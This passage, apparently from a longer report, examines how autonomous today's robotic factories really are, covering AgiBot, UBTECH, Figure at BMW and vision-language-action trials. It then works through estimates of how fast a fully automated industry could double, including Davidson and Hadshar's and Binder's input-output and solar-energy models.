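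China has many recent examples. *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("A visit to the dark factories"), a report from the state news agency Xinhua (Wu and Hong, 2026), describes a machine-tool workshop in Shenyang that can run 24 hours a day. Driverless carts deliver the workpieces, and robot arms load them into more than ten large machining centres. At an ore-processing plant in the same report, robots inspect and clean the site, but the plant still depends on staff, who control the whole process from a centre 2 km away.

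Other claims are harder to assess. *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (Yan, 2026) reports that the electronics company TCL's "unmanned" line makes an air conditioner every seven seconds, which measures its speed but not how long it runs without people. New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* reports Xiaomi's claim that its phone plant is 100 per cent automated and can diagnose and fix its own problems, but a caption in the same article limits the automation to "key manufacturing processes". Visitors from Tsinghua University in April 2025 described automated maintenance that reduced human oversight, which implies that some remained.

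### Robots in robot factories

On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou designed to make 10,000 humanoid robots a year. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026), UBTECH's own robots unstack, load and carry goods there alongside human operators, and software schedules the work. *Roboty tworzą roboty*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that every finished robot goes through more than four hours of testing and then a tunnel of inspection cameras.

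UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do alone, as the Latvian news site MixNews points out in *Роботы делают роботов* (2026). The company plans to finish a robot every ten minutes, though each one takes longer than that to build. At that rate, at least 24 robots would be on test at any moment. The planned output of 10,000 robots a year would take about 1,670 hours, or 32 hours a week, which fits a single human shift. A plant working day and night at the same rate would make more than 52,000 robots a year.

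The robots are also slow. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a comment by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

People do much of the assembly elsewhere too. A photograph in Fortune (2026) shows workers assembling robots at a Beijing plant in May 2026. An article in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, *В сянката на хуманоидните роботи в Китай се разгръща тиха машинна революция*, recounts a BBC visit to the Chinese company CRP Technology, where about 30 people screw, drill and polish industrial robots by hand. Engineers there were working on a prototype that they hope will help build other robots, but so far it could make only simple repeated movements, such as scanning a code.

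### Two trials on production lines

In June 2026, AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, broadcast six days of work from a tablet computer production line in Nanchang. Its humanoids took tablets from a conveyor and placed them in test equipment. AgiBot (2026) reported more than 64 hours of operation, 64,828 tasks and a success rate of 99.99 per cent.

*China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026), an article for the business news service Yicai, gives the working hours as 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. and describes one failure. A robot lost contact with the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to intervene. The robot switched to another station and resumed work about two minutes later. AgiBot may have based its 99.99 per cent success rate on tablets, since two bad ones out of the 17,625 the line produced would give 99.989 per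 cent. If it counted tasks, 99.99 per cent would mean six or seven failures.

Such details matter because a small difference in a success rate can mean a large difference in the number of failures. In another release, AgiBot claims a success rate of "over 99%", but the version distributed by the Australian news agency AAP gives "over 99.9%", which allows only a tenth as many failures.

The robots' performance also depended on a lot of human work. Engineers from AgiBot and the factory had fixed about 60 problems since December, including sensor misreadings that caused collisions. Zhang reports that engineers still have to train the robots for every new task. AgiBot also stationed a quality engineer at one of its suppliers for more than three months, which helped raise the share of components that passed inspection first time from under 60 to over 95 per cent.

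One intervention in 64 hours would amount to about 137 a year in continuous operation. A thousand such lines would need a person about every four minutes. This rate is very rough because it is based on a single event. A replicating factory would need a far lower rate, or machines that could do what the person did.

In 2025 the American company Figure ran its humanoid robot Figure 02 at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports ten-hour shifts, more than 1,250 hours of running and more than 90,000 parts loaded. At three parts per loading, that is about 240 loadings a shift. The targets were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift. The accuracy target therefore still allowed about two failed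 loadings a shift. Assembly Magazine noted that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met the targets.

BMW confirms that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka says the robot's successor will next sort components into trolleys, which other vehicles will take to the employees who assemble the cars.

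| Plant | Reported time without people | What people still do | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, Japan | Nights and weekends for machining; weeks on some lines | Help with spindles and heavy units; programming, maintenance, supervision | Company; trade press for the weeks |
| Machine-tool workshop, Shenyang | Can run 24 hours a day; longest run not reported | Not reported in detail | State news agency |
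| Xiaomi, Beijing | Not reported | Some oversight of maintenance | Company; university visitors |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | None reported | Work alongside the robots; share not disclosed | Company, through the press |
| AgiBot robots, Nanchang | Eleven-hour days for six days, with one reported manual intervention | Other work on the line; training for each new task | Company; partly confirmed by the press |
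| Figure 02 at BMW | Ten-hour shifts; number of interventions not reported | Maintenance and assembly of the cars | Company; BMW confirms the number of cars |

### How reliable AI-controlled robots are

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, an AI model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Published tests of these and similar models show much lower success rates than AgiBot's.

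*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test, at a Siemens factory in Germany. The team trained a two-armed robot to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile, put it in a cardboard box and press it flat, with a one-minute limit for each attempt. They fixed the box and bin in place, added lights and recorded 2,535 demonstrations, totalling about ten hours.

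The final success rate "did not meet expectations". Zhu and colleagues ran two trials of about 30 bags each and reported each kind of failure as a percentage of all failures. Percentages such as 7.7 and 23 are consistent with 13 failures per trial, which would be a success rate of roughly 57 per cent, but also with 26 failures per trial. In 65 per cent of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. The robot also picked up several bags at once or gripped a bag badly.

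Laboratory tests on simpler tasks give similar results. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, reports success rates from 8 per cent on a precise Lego task to 65 per cent on arranging objects, with 40 attempts at each. Another robot picked up three toys in 48 per cent of its attempts. In *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026), a baseline model trained on 203 demonstrations earned 50 to 78 per cent of the available points for moving cups and other objects. These tests were meant to compare methods, not to reach factory standards, so the scores are not an upper limit on what the technology can do.

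AgiBot's task was highly repetitive, and its engineers had months to remove faults. The Siemens bags were transparent, flexible and piled at random, and the team had about two weeks on site. Orderly surroundings and long preparation can make up for a robot's limited skill, as the feeding points did for the self-copying cubes. A replicating factory would need this preparation for thousands of tasks. After visiting a robot training centre, Tech Buzz China put the human demonstration needed at roughly 200 to 300 hours per task. At 250 hours each, 1,000 tasks would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working for a year.

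Success per attempt is also an incomplete measure of autonomy, and the time between human interventions would be a better guide. *Habilis-β* (2026) argues that the main burden in production is often how frequently people must step in because small errors accumulate or a robot freezes after hours of work. Laboratory tests usually miss this because someone resets the scene after each attempt.

### Why correction matters more than precision

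Suppose that building a copy takes 10,000 operations, each succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, and failures are independent. On average, ten operations fail per copy. If every operation has to succeed, the chance of a good copy is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005.

If inspection and repair correct 99 per cent of the failures, the chance that an operation leaves a lasting fault drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The chance of a good copy then rises to 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

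| Success per operation | No correction | 90% of failures corrected | 99% of failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Practically zero | 0.00005 | 0.37 |
| 99.9% | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 99.99% | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Correcting 99 per cent of failures would have the same effect as making every operation a hundred times more reliable. Correction is usually easier, because one test station can check the work of many machines, and two independent checks that each catch 90 per cent of faults together catch 99 per cent. Tools also lose precision as they wear, and inspection can reveal a worn tool before it spoils more parts or passes its errors on to a copy.

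It is optimistic to assume that repeated checks miss faults independently. Zhu and colleagues found that many failures came from cameras with a poor view of the objects, so a second check through the same camera would probably miss the same faults. False alarms also add work. If inspection wrongly rejects one good operation in 1,000, the factory makes about ten needless repairs per copy, as many as the necessary ones.

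### Repair by robots

No robot in the trials above repaired another machine. Repair involves finding the faulty part, shutting down the machine safely, removing whatever is in the way, fitting a replacement and testing the result. The nearest examples are simpler swaps of units designed to be easy to remove. UBTECH claims that its Walker S2 can exchange one of its two batteries in about three minutes, and the Truss Links, Columbia University's modular robots, replaced a whole module under an operator's control.

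Figure 02's most frequent hardware failure was in the forearm, where motors, cables and a circuit board share a cramped space that is hard to cool. For the next model, Figure's engineers removed the board and the moving cables. A factory without people would have to repair each broken forearm, detect that forearms kept breaking, trace the cause and change the design.

A larger factory needs more repairs. If 1,000 machines each break down once every 1,000 hours on average, one breaks down every hour. If a robot takes four hours over each repair, at least four repair robots are busy all the time, and they break down too. If one repair in 20 needs a person, people have to help about 440 times a year.

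### What space changes

Lunar dust is abrasive because no wind or water has worn its grains smooth, and it clings to surfaces through static electricity. On the Apollo missions it scratched visors and clogged the joints of spacesuits within days. In a factory it would wear bearings, cover solar panels and obscure the cameras needed for inspection. The vacuum also makes cooling harder, which would worsen problems like those in Figure's forearm.

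Radiation can damage chips or flip bits in their memory. The Siemens robot ran on a powerful desktop graphics processor, while processors built to withstand space are generally much slower. A lunar factory could bury its computers under soil and have several of them check each other's results. But a factory that used chips as advanced as the Siemens robot's would probably have to import its control hardware.

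A lunar factory can't order spare parts as a factory on Earth can, so it has to store or make them. If an average of 50 parts fail at random each year and all the parts are identical, a stock of about 67 spares has a 99 per cent chance of lasting the year. If there are 50 different parts and each fails once a year on average, the factory needs nearly 300 spares for the same chance. This favours designs like Ellery's, which uses a few standard components throughout.

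Signal delay limits help from Earth. Figure 02 had two seconds to place its parts to within 5 mm, but a signal takes 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. A lunar robot would therefore have to correct a slipping part by itself, although people on Earth could still plan work and diagnose breakdowns. In the asteroid belt, exchanging ten questions and answers with Earth about a fault could take up to about 12 hours. Freitas and Merkle envisage early replicators being controlled from outside, with later ones gradually taking over more of the control themselves.

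### Would general AI remove the control problem?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that AI able to do all human cognitive work could also do physical work. Binder reasons that doing every remote job already requires spatial reasoning, prediction of physical events and real-time control, so an AI with those skills would only need to be given a machine to operate.

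Binder does not think hardware is the obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for more than half a century, but engineers had to program each movement in advance. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and other remote-controlled machines have built underwater structures and performed surgery. Binder concludes that machines can do skilled physical work under competent control, and that AI could supply that control. His estimates of economic growth assume that AI does supply it.

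The argument is strong for planning, handling most exceptions and redesign, which depend largely on reasoning. Binder points out that AI systems have begun to prove open mathematical problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. More capable AI would probably also have prevented some of the Siemens failures. The team had to give up shaking the bags to settle their contents, partly because the model had no memory and could not keep track of a repeated movement. A better controller could also have used the camera on the robot's second arm for another view.

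Proofs and code do not measure how often a gripper drops a part or how long a robot's wrist lasts. Remote manipulators show that machines can do skilled work while people build them, service them and supply their spare parts, but not that a group of machines can keep itself running for years. Some of the Truss Links' attempts failed because of low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections, even though a practised human operator, and thus a general intelligence, was controlling them.

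General AI might also solve these hardware problems, by designing sturdier joints, better sensors and machines that robots can easily take apart. Binder himself writes that current systems are not close to general AI, so nobody can test this directly yet. A trial on Earth could still measure much of what is missing. Engineers could close a machine shop to people for a year, supply only metal stock and electronic components, have robots do every repair, and publish each request for human help. People could control the robots remotely at first. If the shop broke down even then, the cause would lie in the hardware, sensing or repair methods at least as much as in the lack of AI.

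## How fast a fully automated industry could double

If an industry could run, repair and expand itself without people, its doubling time would depend on how much new equipment its existing equipment makes in a year, how fast equipment wears out, and how long new equipment takes to install. Two sets of estimates, from 2025 and 2026, put the doubling time on Earth at about a year.

### A formula for doubling time

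Suppose an industry makes new equipment worth r times its existing equipment every year. A fraction d of its equipment wears out each year, and new equipment enters service L years after the industry makes it. If the industry reinvests all its output, it grows at a steady rate g, where

g + d = r·e^(−gL)

The left side is the new equipment the industry needs each year for growth and replacement, as a share of what it already has. The right side is the new equipment that enters service, which the industry made L years earlier, when it was smaller. The faster the industry grows, the more a delay reduces the right side. The doubling time is 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The rate g compounds continuously, so a rate of 0.79 a year means that output rises by about 120 per cent in a year, not 79 per cent.

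If r = 1 and d = 0.07, the industry doubles in 0.75 years with no delay and in 1.06 years with a six-month delay. The table varies r and the delay but keeps wear (d) at 7 per cent a year.

| Delay before new equipment works | Doubling time if r = 1 | Doubling time if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 years | 0.36 years |
| 6 months | 1.06 years | 0.64 years |
| 1 year | 1.33 years | 0.85 years |
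| 2 years | 1.78 years | 1.22 years |

Making equipment twice as productive halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but shortens it by less than a third if the delay is two years. The minimum copying time given earlier for Ellery's lunar module comes from a simpler version of the same calculation, which uses energy instead of value and leaves out wear and delay.

### Two rough estimates of a year

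In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make two estimates of how fast a fully automated industry could double. The paper is a self-described "rough research note" from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They assume that physical technology stays as it is today, but that cheap, plentiful AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies.

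Their preferred method divides the value that factories add in a year by the value of the factories' equipment and buildings. For US manufacturing in 2022, they give $2.6 billion of output from $5.4 billion of physical capital, so r is about 0.48 and manufacturing takes about two years to produce output worth as much as its capital. With 7 per cent wear and a six-month delay, the formula above also gives a doubling time of about two years.

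Davidson and Hadshar must have meant trillions in the figures they cite from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Opportimes' *Manufacturing Industry and GDP in the United States* gives the Bureau's output figure for 2022 as $2.794 trillion, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, in *U.S. KTI industries, by value added and share of GDP* (2024), gives $2.894 trillion. The capital figure must be in trillions too, since hotels and other accommodation alone held $579 billion of fixed assets that year, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the Bureau's data. The ratio is unaffected because the same error applies to both output and capital. The higher output figures would raise r slightly, to between 0.52 and 0.54.

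Davidson and Hadshar make several adjustments to reduce their estimate of the doubling time from two years to one. They treat the time needed to build factories, often more than a year, as a small factor because very ambitious projects have taken less. Their calculation also leaves out human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing equipment, but they expect the gain from round-the-clock operation to outweigh that cost. They then suppose that very capable AI managers would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Most of the reduction comes from this last step, which is a guess about AI that does not yet exist.

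The ratio also has a more basic weakness. It covers factories that make food and medicines as well as those that make machines, and it leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which would also have to double.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much, and expert AI control might double that, so its work could be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

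Davidson and Hadshar think this is too fast. A robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, new factories would have to earn back their cost in one year, making this charge ten times as high. Building factories in weeks would also be very expensive. They therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then reduce it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

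A further problem with using wages is that a robot's earnings depend on how scarce workers are, and a large population of robots would make labour much less scarce. If an hour of robot labour sold for a tenth of today's wage, the payback time would rise from five months to more than four years, even though building a robot would take no more steel or machine time. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method, which seems right. Their conclusions also vary a little, from first doublings on the order of a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

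### Learning curves and animal populations

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up because production usually gets cheaper as an industry gains experience. If robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. In the studies Davidson and Hadshar collect, costs halve after production doubles 1 to 10 times in the chemical industry, 1 to 2.5 times in hardware, and about 3 times in the economy as a whole. They conclude that the number of robots would double 1 to 5 times before its growth rate doubled.

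Suppose the number of robots takes one year to double at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this continued forever, the intervals would add up to six years and the number of robots would be infinite by then, so something must interrupt the pattern sooner.

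Installation time could limit how fast the industry doubles. If r rises from 1 to 8 in the formula but the six-month installation delay remains, the doubling time falls from 1.06 years to 0.29, which is just over a quarter of its original length rather than an eighth. Construction would have to get faster as robots get cheaper for the doubling time to fall in proportion.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest, based on how fast organisms reproduce, that robots could eventually double in days or weeks at the fastest. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days. Rat populations, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks.

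Animals show that complex bodies can multiply quickly, but they eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas a fully automated industry would have to smelt its own metal.

Davidson and Hadshar also check whether the Earth would fill up with robots before doubling became that fast. If robots used 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. Extending the learning curves over this range reduces a one-year doubling time to a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle case, and less than a second in the fastest. No factory could double in less than a second, so the last result mainly shows that learning curves don't account for physical limits. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other kind of equipment, with a slower learning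 curve than robots, could limit the growth of the whole industry.

### Counting what every industry needs

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, accounts for the mines and power stations that Davidson and Hadshar's ratio leaves out. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds data on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out.

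An imaginary economy with two industries shows how the supply chain slows doubling. To make $1 of machines a year, the machine plants need $1 of installed machines and $0.20 of steel a year. To make $1 of steel a year, the steelworks need $1.50 of installed machines. Nothing wears out, and every new machine is put to work immediately. If steel required no machines, the machine plants would double in 0.69 years. But making the $0.20 of steel takes another $0.30 of machines at the steelworks, so the economy needs $1.30 of installed machines for every $1 of machines it makes in a year. It therefore grows at a rate of 1/1.3, or 0.77 a year, and doubles in 0.90 years.

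Binder does the same for all 398 industries at once. If x lists their outputs, they must satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here Ax is the materials the industries use up, Dx is the replacement of worn-out capital, and Bx is the capital they need to produce x. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. In this equation, it is the value of g for which a single mix of industries keeps every product in balance while all of them grow together. An economy with a different mix, such as today's, has to change that mix before it can grow steadily at that rate.

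The tables are in dollars, but for a uniform product, a change in price does not affect the calculated growth rate. If the price of steel doubled in the two-industry economy, $1 of machines would need $0.40 of steel, but $1 of steel would be half as much metal and would need only $0.75 of machines. The steel for $1 of machines would still require $0.40 × 0.75 = $0.30 of machines, so the growth rate would stay the same. Davidson and Hadshar's ratio does depend on prices, because factories appear to copy themselves faster when the price of what they sell rises relative to the price of what they own.

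Prices matter when an industry's products differ widely. Much of the capital data covers only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder has to assume that all the industries in a group need the same amount of capital per dollar of output. To compare countries, he also used coarser tables with 45 industries. These give 0.54 a year for the United States instead of 0.61, so grouping has a modest effect on the result. Most other rich countries fall between 0.39 (Germany) and 0.68 (France).

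Binder also notes that in 1945 the method's inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy of 1950 still resembled the one in his tables. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent, a far larger change than Leontief had to predict.

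### The cost of replacing workers

If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the US economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year. Binder then adds the cost of the machines that would do the work, giving every industry computing power in proportion to its wage bill and robot bodies for its physical jobs.

Binder's central case assumes a $30,000 robot body that works almost continuously and replaces about four full-time workers. The computing comes from servers that cost $425,000 each, including their share of the building, power supply and cooling. He calculates that one server could replace about 130 workers, which works out to roughly $3,300 of hardware per worker. He takes the computing needs of a human mind from a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

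In May 2026 Binder revised the robot and computing figures in the first part of the series to make them more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The table gives the revised doubling times. "Emergency" means that every plant runs around the clock, as in wartime, stopping only for normal maintenance.

| How much existing plants work | Free labour | Central costs | Ten times the central costs |
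|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.90 years | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Emergency | 0.82 years | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 0.50 years | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

The central result for emergency operation is a growth rate of 0.788 a year, which gives a doubling time of about ten and a half months. Binder expects an automated economy to grow at a rate between those in the last two rows of the table, because robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people.

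Robots and servers have little effect in the central case because they make up only about 2 per cent of the fastest-growing economy's output. A tenfold increase in costs is a severe test for the robot body, which would then cost $300,000, but a weaker one for computing. If matching a human mind took 100 times as much computing as Binder's central figure, which Carlsmith's range could allow, a server would replace only 1.3 workers, at about $330,000 per worker. Binder expects the cost of computing for any given level of ability to keep falling, so this might slow growth only temporarily.

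### The assumption behind the result

All these growth rates assume that AI and robots can already do all the work, so they are not evidence for full autonomy. Binder converts each industry's wages into a number of robots and servers without testing whether those machines could do the jobs.

The tenfold test does not remove this difficulty. It accounts for robots that are expensive or slow, such as UBTECH's Walker S2. If robots work at half speed, the industry needs twice as many. But a robot that cannot repair a broken gearbox cannot replace the mechanic at any price, and no robot in the factory trials described earlier repaired another machine.

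The figures for wear also depend on people, because they come from the ages at which owners retired machines that people maintained. If robots maintained machines less well and wear rose from 7 to 20 per cent a year, Binder's central rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.66 under the simple formula without delay, and the doubling time would lengthen from 0.88 years to about 1.05. Imperfect maintenance would therefore be tolerable, provided robots could do enough of it to keep production going.

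Binder acknowledges that he assumes full automation. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that this "may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics". That is fair, but his tables cannot settle the technical question either. Someone who reposted a 2026 podcast interview with Binder, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such growth to be possible but give little indication of how likely it is. Such growth is possible only if the machines can do the work. The rate also describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. It leaves out the time needed to get there, and too few chips or a few tasks left to people could slow that transition.

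### Poorer ores and slower construction

An economy that doubles repeatedly has to mine poorer ores. An ore with half the metal content requires digging and crushing twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. The average grade of mined copper has already fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, the poorest ore in use would contain about 0.15 per cent copper, and that mining copper would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne.

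In rock with less than about 0.1 per cent copper, the copper atoms are scattered through the rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy that doubled every 1.2 years would grow tenfold in only about four years, so it would approach this barrier quickly. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, and motors wound with it are only about 1.3 times as large. Binder finds that poorer metal ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy.

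Fuel has a greater effect. If oil and gas needed five times as much capital, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil.

Construction delays have a similar effect. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder expects robot crews to finish in three to six months. He points out that materials sit unused for only about half the construction time on average, because the last of them go in just before the factory opens.

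Starting from Binder's rate of 0.79 a year with 7 per cent wear, the simple formula gives 0.58 a year if everything is delayed by six months and 0.66 if the delay is three months. The tables from his detailed model show the same two figures. The model's 398 industries are needed to find the starting rate, but the effect of a delay can be calculated from that rate, the wear and the length of the delay.

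The next table adds his adjustments one after another. The third row doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel. The fourth assumes delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures.

| Included in the estimate | Emergency operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.82 years | 0.50 years |
| + robots and computing | 0.88 years | 0.55 years |
| + costlier mining and fuel | 1.0 years | 0.58 years |
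| + delays | 1.2 years | 0.73 years |
| + consumption by people | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

### Who would buy the output

At the von Neumann growth rate, nobody consumes anything. The economy makes machinery, metal and factories only to make more of them. One could reasonably ask who would pay for this, and Binder's reply has two parts.

Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary human wants could absorb several doublings. He calculates that if the economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services going to people. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take about five and a half years.

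The 20-month figure leaves out some of his own adjustments. It corresponds to half of a full-reinvestment growth rate of about 0.83 a year. Halving 0.59, the rate after delays and costlier mining, gives a doubling time of about 28 months.

The other part of the reply is competition. Suppose two countries start equal and could each grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first produces more than twice as much. Firms that want market share and states that want military power would therefore have a strong reason to keep investing, even when consumers did not need the output. This explains why growth might continue, but it is a prediction about politics and has no support in the input-output tables. Governments could also agree to grow more slowly, though Binder doubts that such an agreement would last.

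Economists often use the Ramsey model to calculate how much a society would choose to save. It gives a growth rate of (λ − ρ)/η, where λ is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With λ = 0.59, ρ = 0.10 and η = 1.5, growth is 0.33 a year, close to the 0.32 used for the last row of the table. A high risk of disaster would raise ρ and slow growth further, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see.

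Binder measures growth in physical output and does not convert it into gross domestic product. If machines made everything, manufactured goods would become extremely cheap, and a thousandfold increase in their quantity might add much less to measured income.

### Methods suited to machines

So far, Binder's economy uses the methods of 2017, with robots replacing human workers. In the third part of the series, he lets the methods change but still assumes no new inventions. His central estimate of the growth rate then rises to between 1 and 2 per year, which means the economy doubles in four to eight months.

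Some savings come from removing what only people need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. With construction as fast as the best examples today, this alone raises the rate to 0.88 a year. Binder is most confident about this change. He also assumes that AI would bring average plants closer to the best ones in their industry, which raises the rate only a little.

Cheaper, less durable equipment could matter more. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years does almost all its work after the economy has grown so large that the machine's output is negligible, so it makes more sense to build a lighter one that wears out sooner. Cheap labour also favours methods that use more workers and less equipment. With all four changes, the rate is about 1.3 to 1.4 a year, depending on how flimsy the equipment can be.

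The tables for earlier decades support the last of these ideas. The US von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because industry has replaced workers with machinery. A steel mill in 1947 used less capital per tonne than a modern one but employed far more people, which would be an advantage if cheap robots did the work. When Binder combines the best methods from five different years with most of the other changes, he gets a growth rate of about 1.7 to 1.8 a year, or doubling in less than five months.

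These higher figures are less reliable. Matching a 1947 product to a 2017 one works for aluminium but not for electronics, and nobody has designed a factory full of machines meant to last one year. Such machines would also break down more often, so the figures depend even more on robots being able to repair them.

### Whether solar power can copy itself fast enough

An economy can't grow faster than its energy supply for long, and Binder's fastest cases burn fossil fuels. For an all-electric economy, the first part of the series gives growth rates of 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, at the costs expected for 2030. The economy would then double in 1.4 or 1.5 years, not accounting for delays and consumption.

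Binder's adjustment for costlier mining and fuel is meant to cover the switch to renewable energy, but it reduces the rate only to 0.70, so the doubling time of 1.2 years after delays looks too short for a solar economy. With an average delay of three and a half months, midway between his values for equipment and structures, the formula reduces the solar case's rate from 0.45 to about 0.39, which gives a doubling time of roughly 1.8 years. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be about three and a half years. The solar case also includes only four hours of battery storage, not enough to run factories through the night.

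The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* analyses growth using payback time, the time an industry's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself. For solar electricity with present technology this is about 1.6 years, compared with about a month for machine tools and less than three weeks for steel. Since the economy cannot grow faster than its electricity supply, solar's payback time alone limits the growth rate to 0.64 a year. Present-day solar power could therefore support a doubling time of a year or two, but not Binder's four to eight months.

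Much of a modern panel's mass is there to protect it for 25 years. Binder designs a panel that has to last only one. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that works at a thickness of half a micrometre. Machines would roll it out over the ground and staple it down. The payback time of the film is easy to calculate:

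1. Sunlight at a good site averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night.
2. The film turns 25 per cent of this into electricity, and dust, heat and other losses take a fifth of that, which leaves 40 watts.
3. Making a square metre of film takes 4.08 megajoules.
4. At 40 watts, the film produces that much in about 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days.

The rest of the system takes much more energy to make than the film. If converters, iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 km of power lines are included, the time the system needs to generate the energy used to make it rises to 10.4 days.

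The factories that make all this also take energy to build. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because a smelter runs for decades. But if the economy grows at a rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old and has had little time to earn back the energy in it. Binder estimates the total payback time in days as 10.4 + 154g, where g is the growth rate per day. Growth can be no faster than one divided by the payback time, so

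g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

which gives g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Without the factories it would have been about 7 days. Delays in making and assembling the parts raise it to 16 days. Across several versions of the system, with up to 12 days lost at every step in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

The two-week doubling time is a limit for energy alone, and Binder does not claim that a whole economy could double that fast. When he makes energy free in the model of present-day industry, the growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit it. He thinks mining and smelting could keep up with a faster energy supply, but he is much less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains.

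The design is also untested. Nobody has deployed perovskite panels of this kind at scale, and the battery depends on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours but not for a year. Binder used an AI model to size the lightest plant for each of 36 manufacturing steps, and some results are far below present practice. His delivery vehicles recover their energy in 38 days, compared with 732 days for American trucking today. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, between two and three doublings from today's 18 terawatts. Other designs might avoid caesium, though, and seawater could supply iodine.

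A lunar factory could not copy this system. About two-thirds of the film's mass is plastic, which needs carbon and hydrogen, and the batteries take in oxygen from the air. The factory would need panels made of glass and metal, and it would have to either store energy in a sealed system or shut down at night. The energy limits calculated earlier for Ellery's module therefore remain the better guide for the Moon.

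## From today's industry to an automated one, on Earth and on the Moon

An economy that could eventually double every year would grow more slowly than that in its first year of full automation. Yearly doubling depends on a mix of industries dominated by machinery, metals and construction, while today's factories mostly supply consumers. The second part of Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the shift to that mix would take.

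### A small automated sector in a large economy

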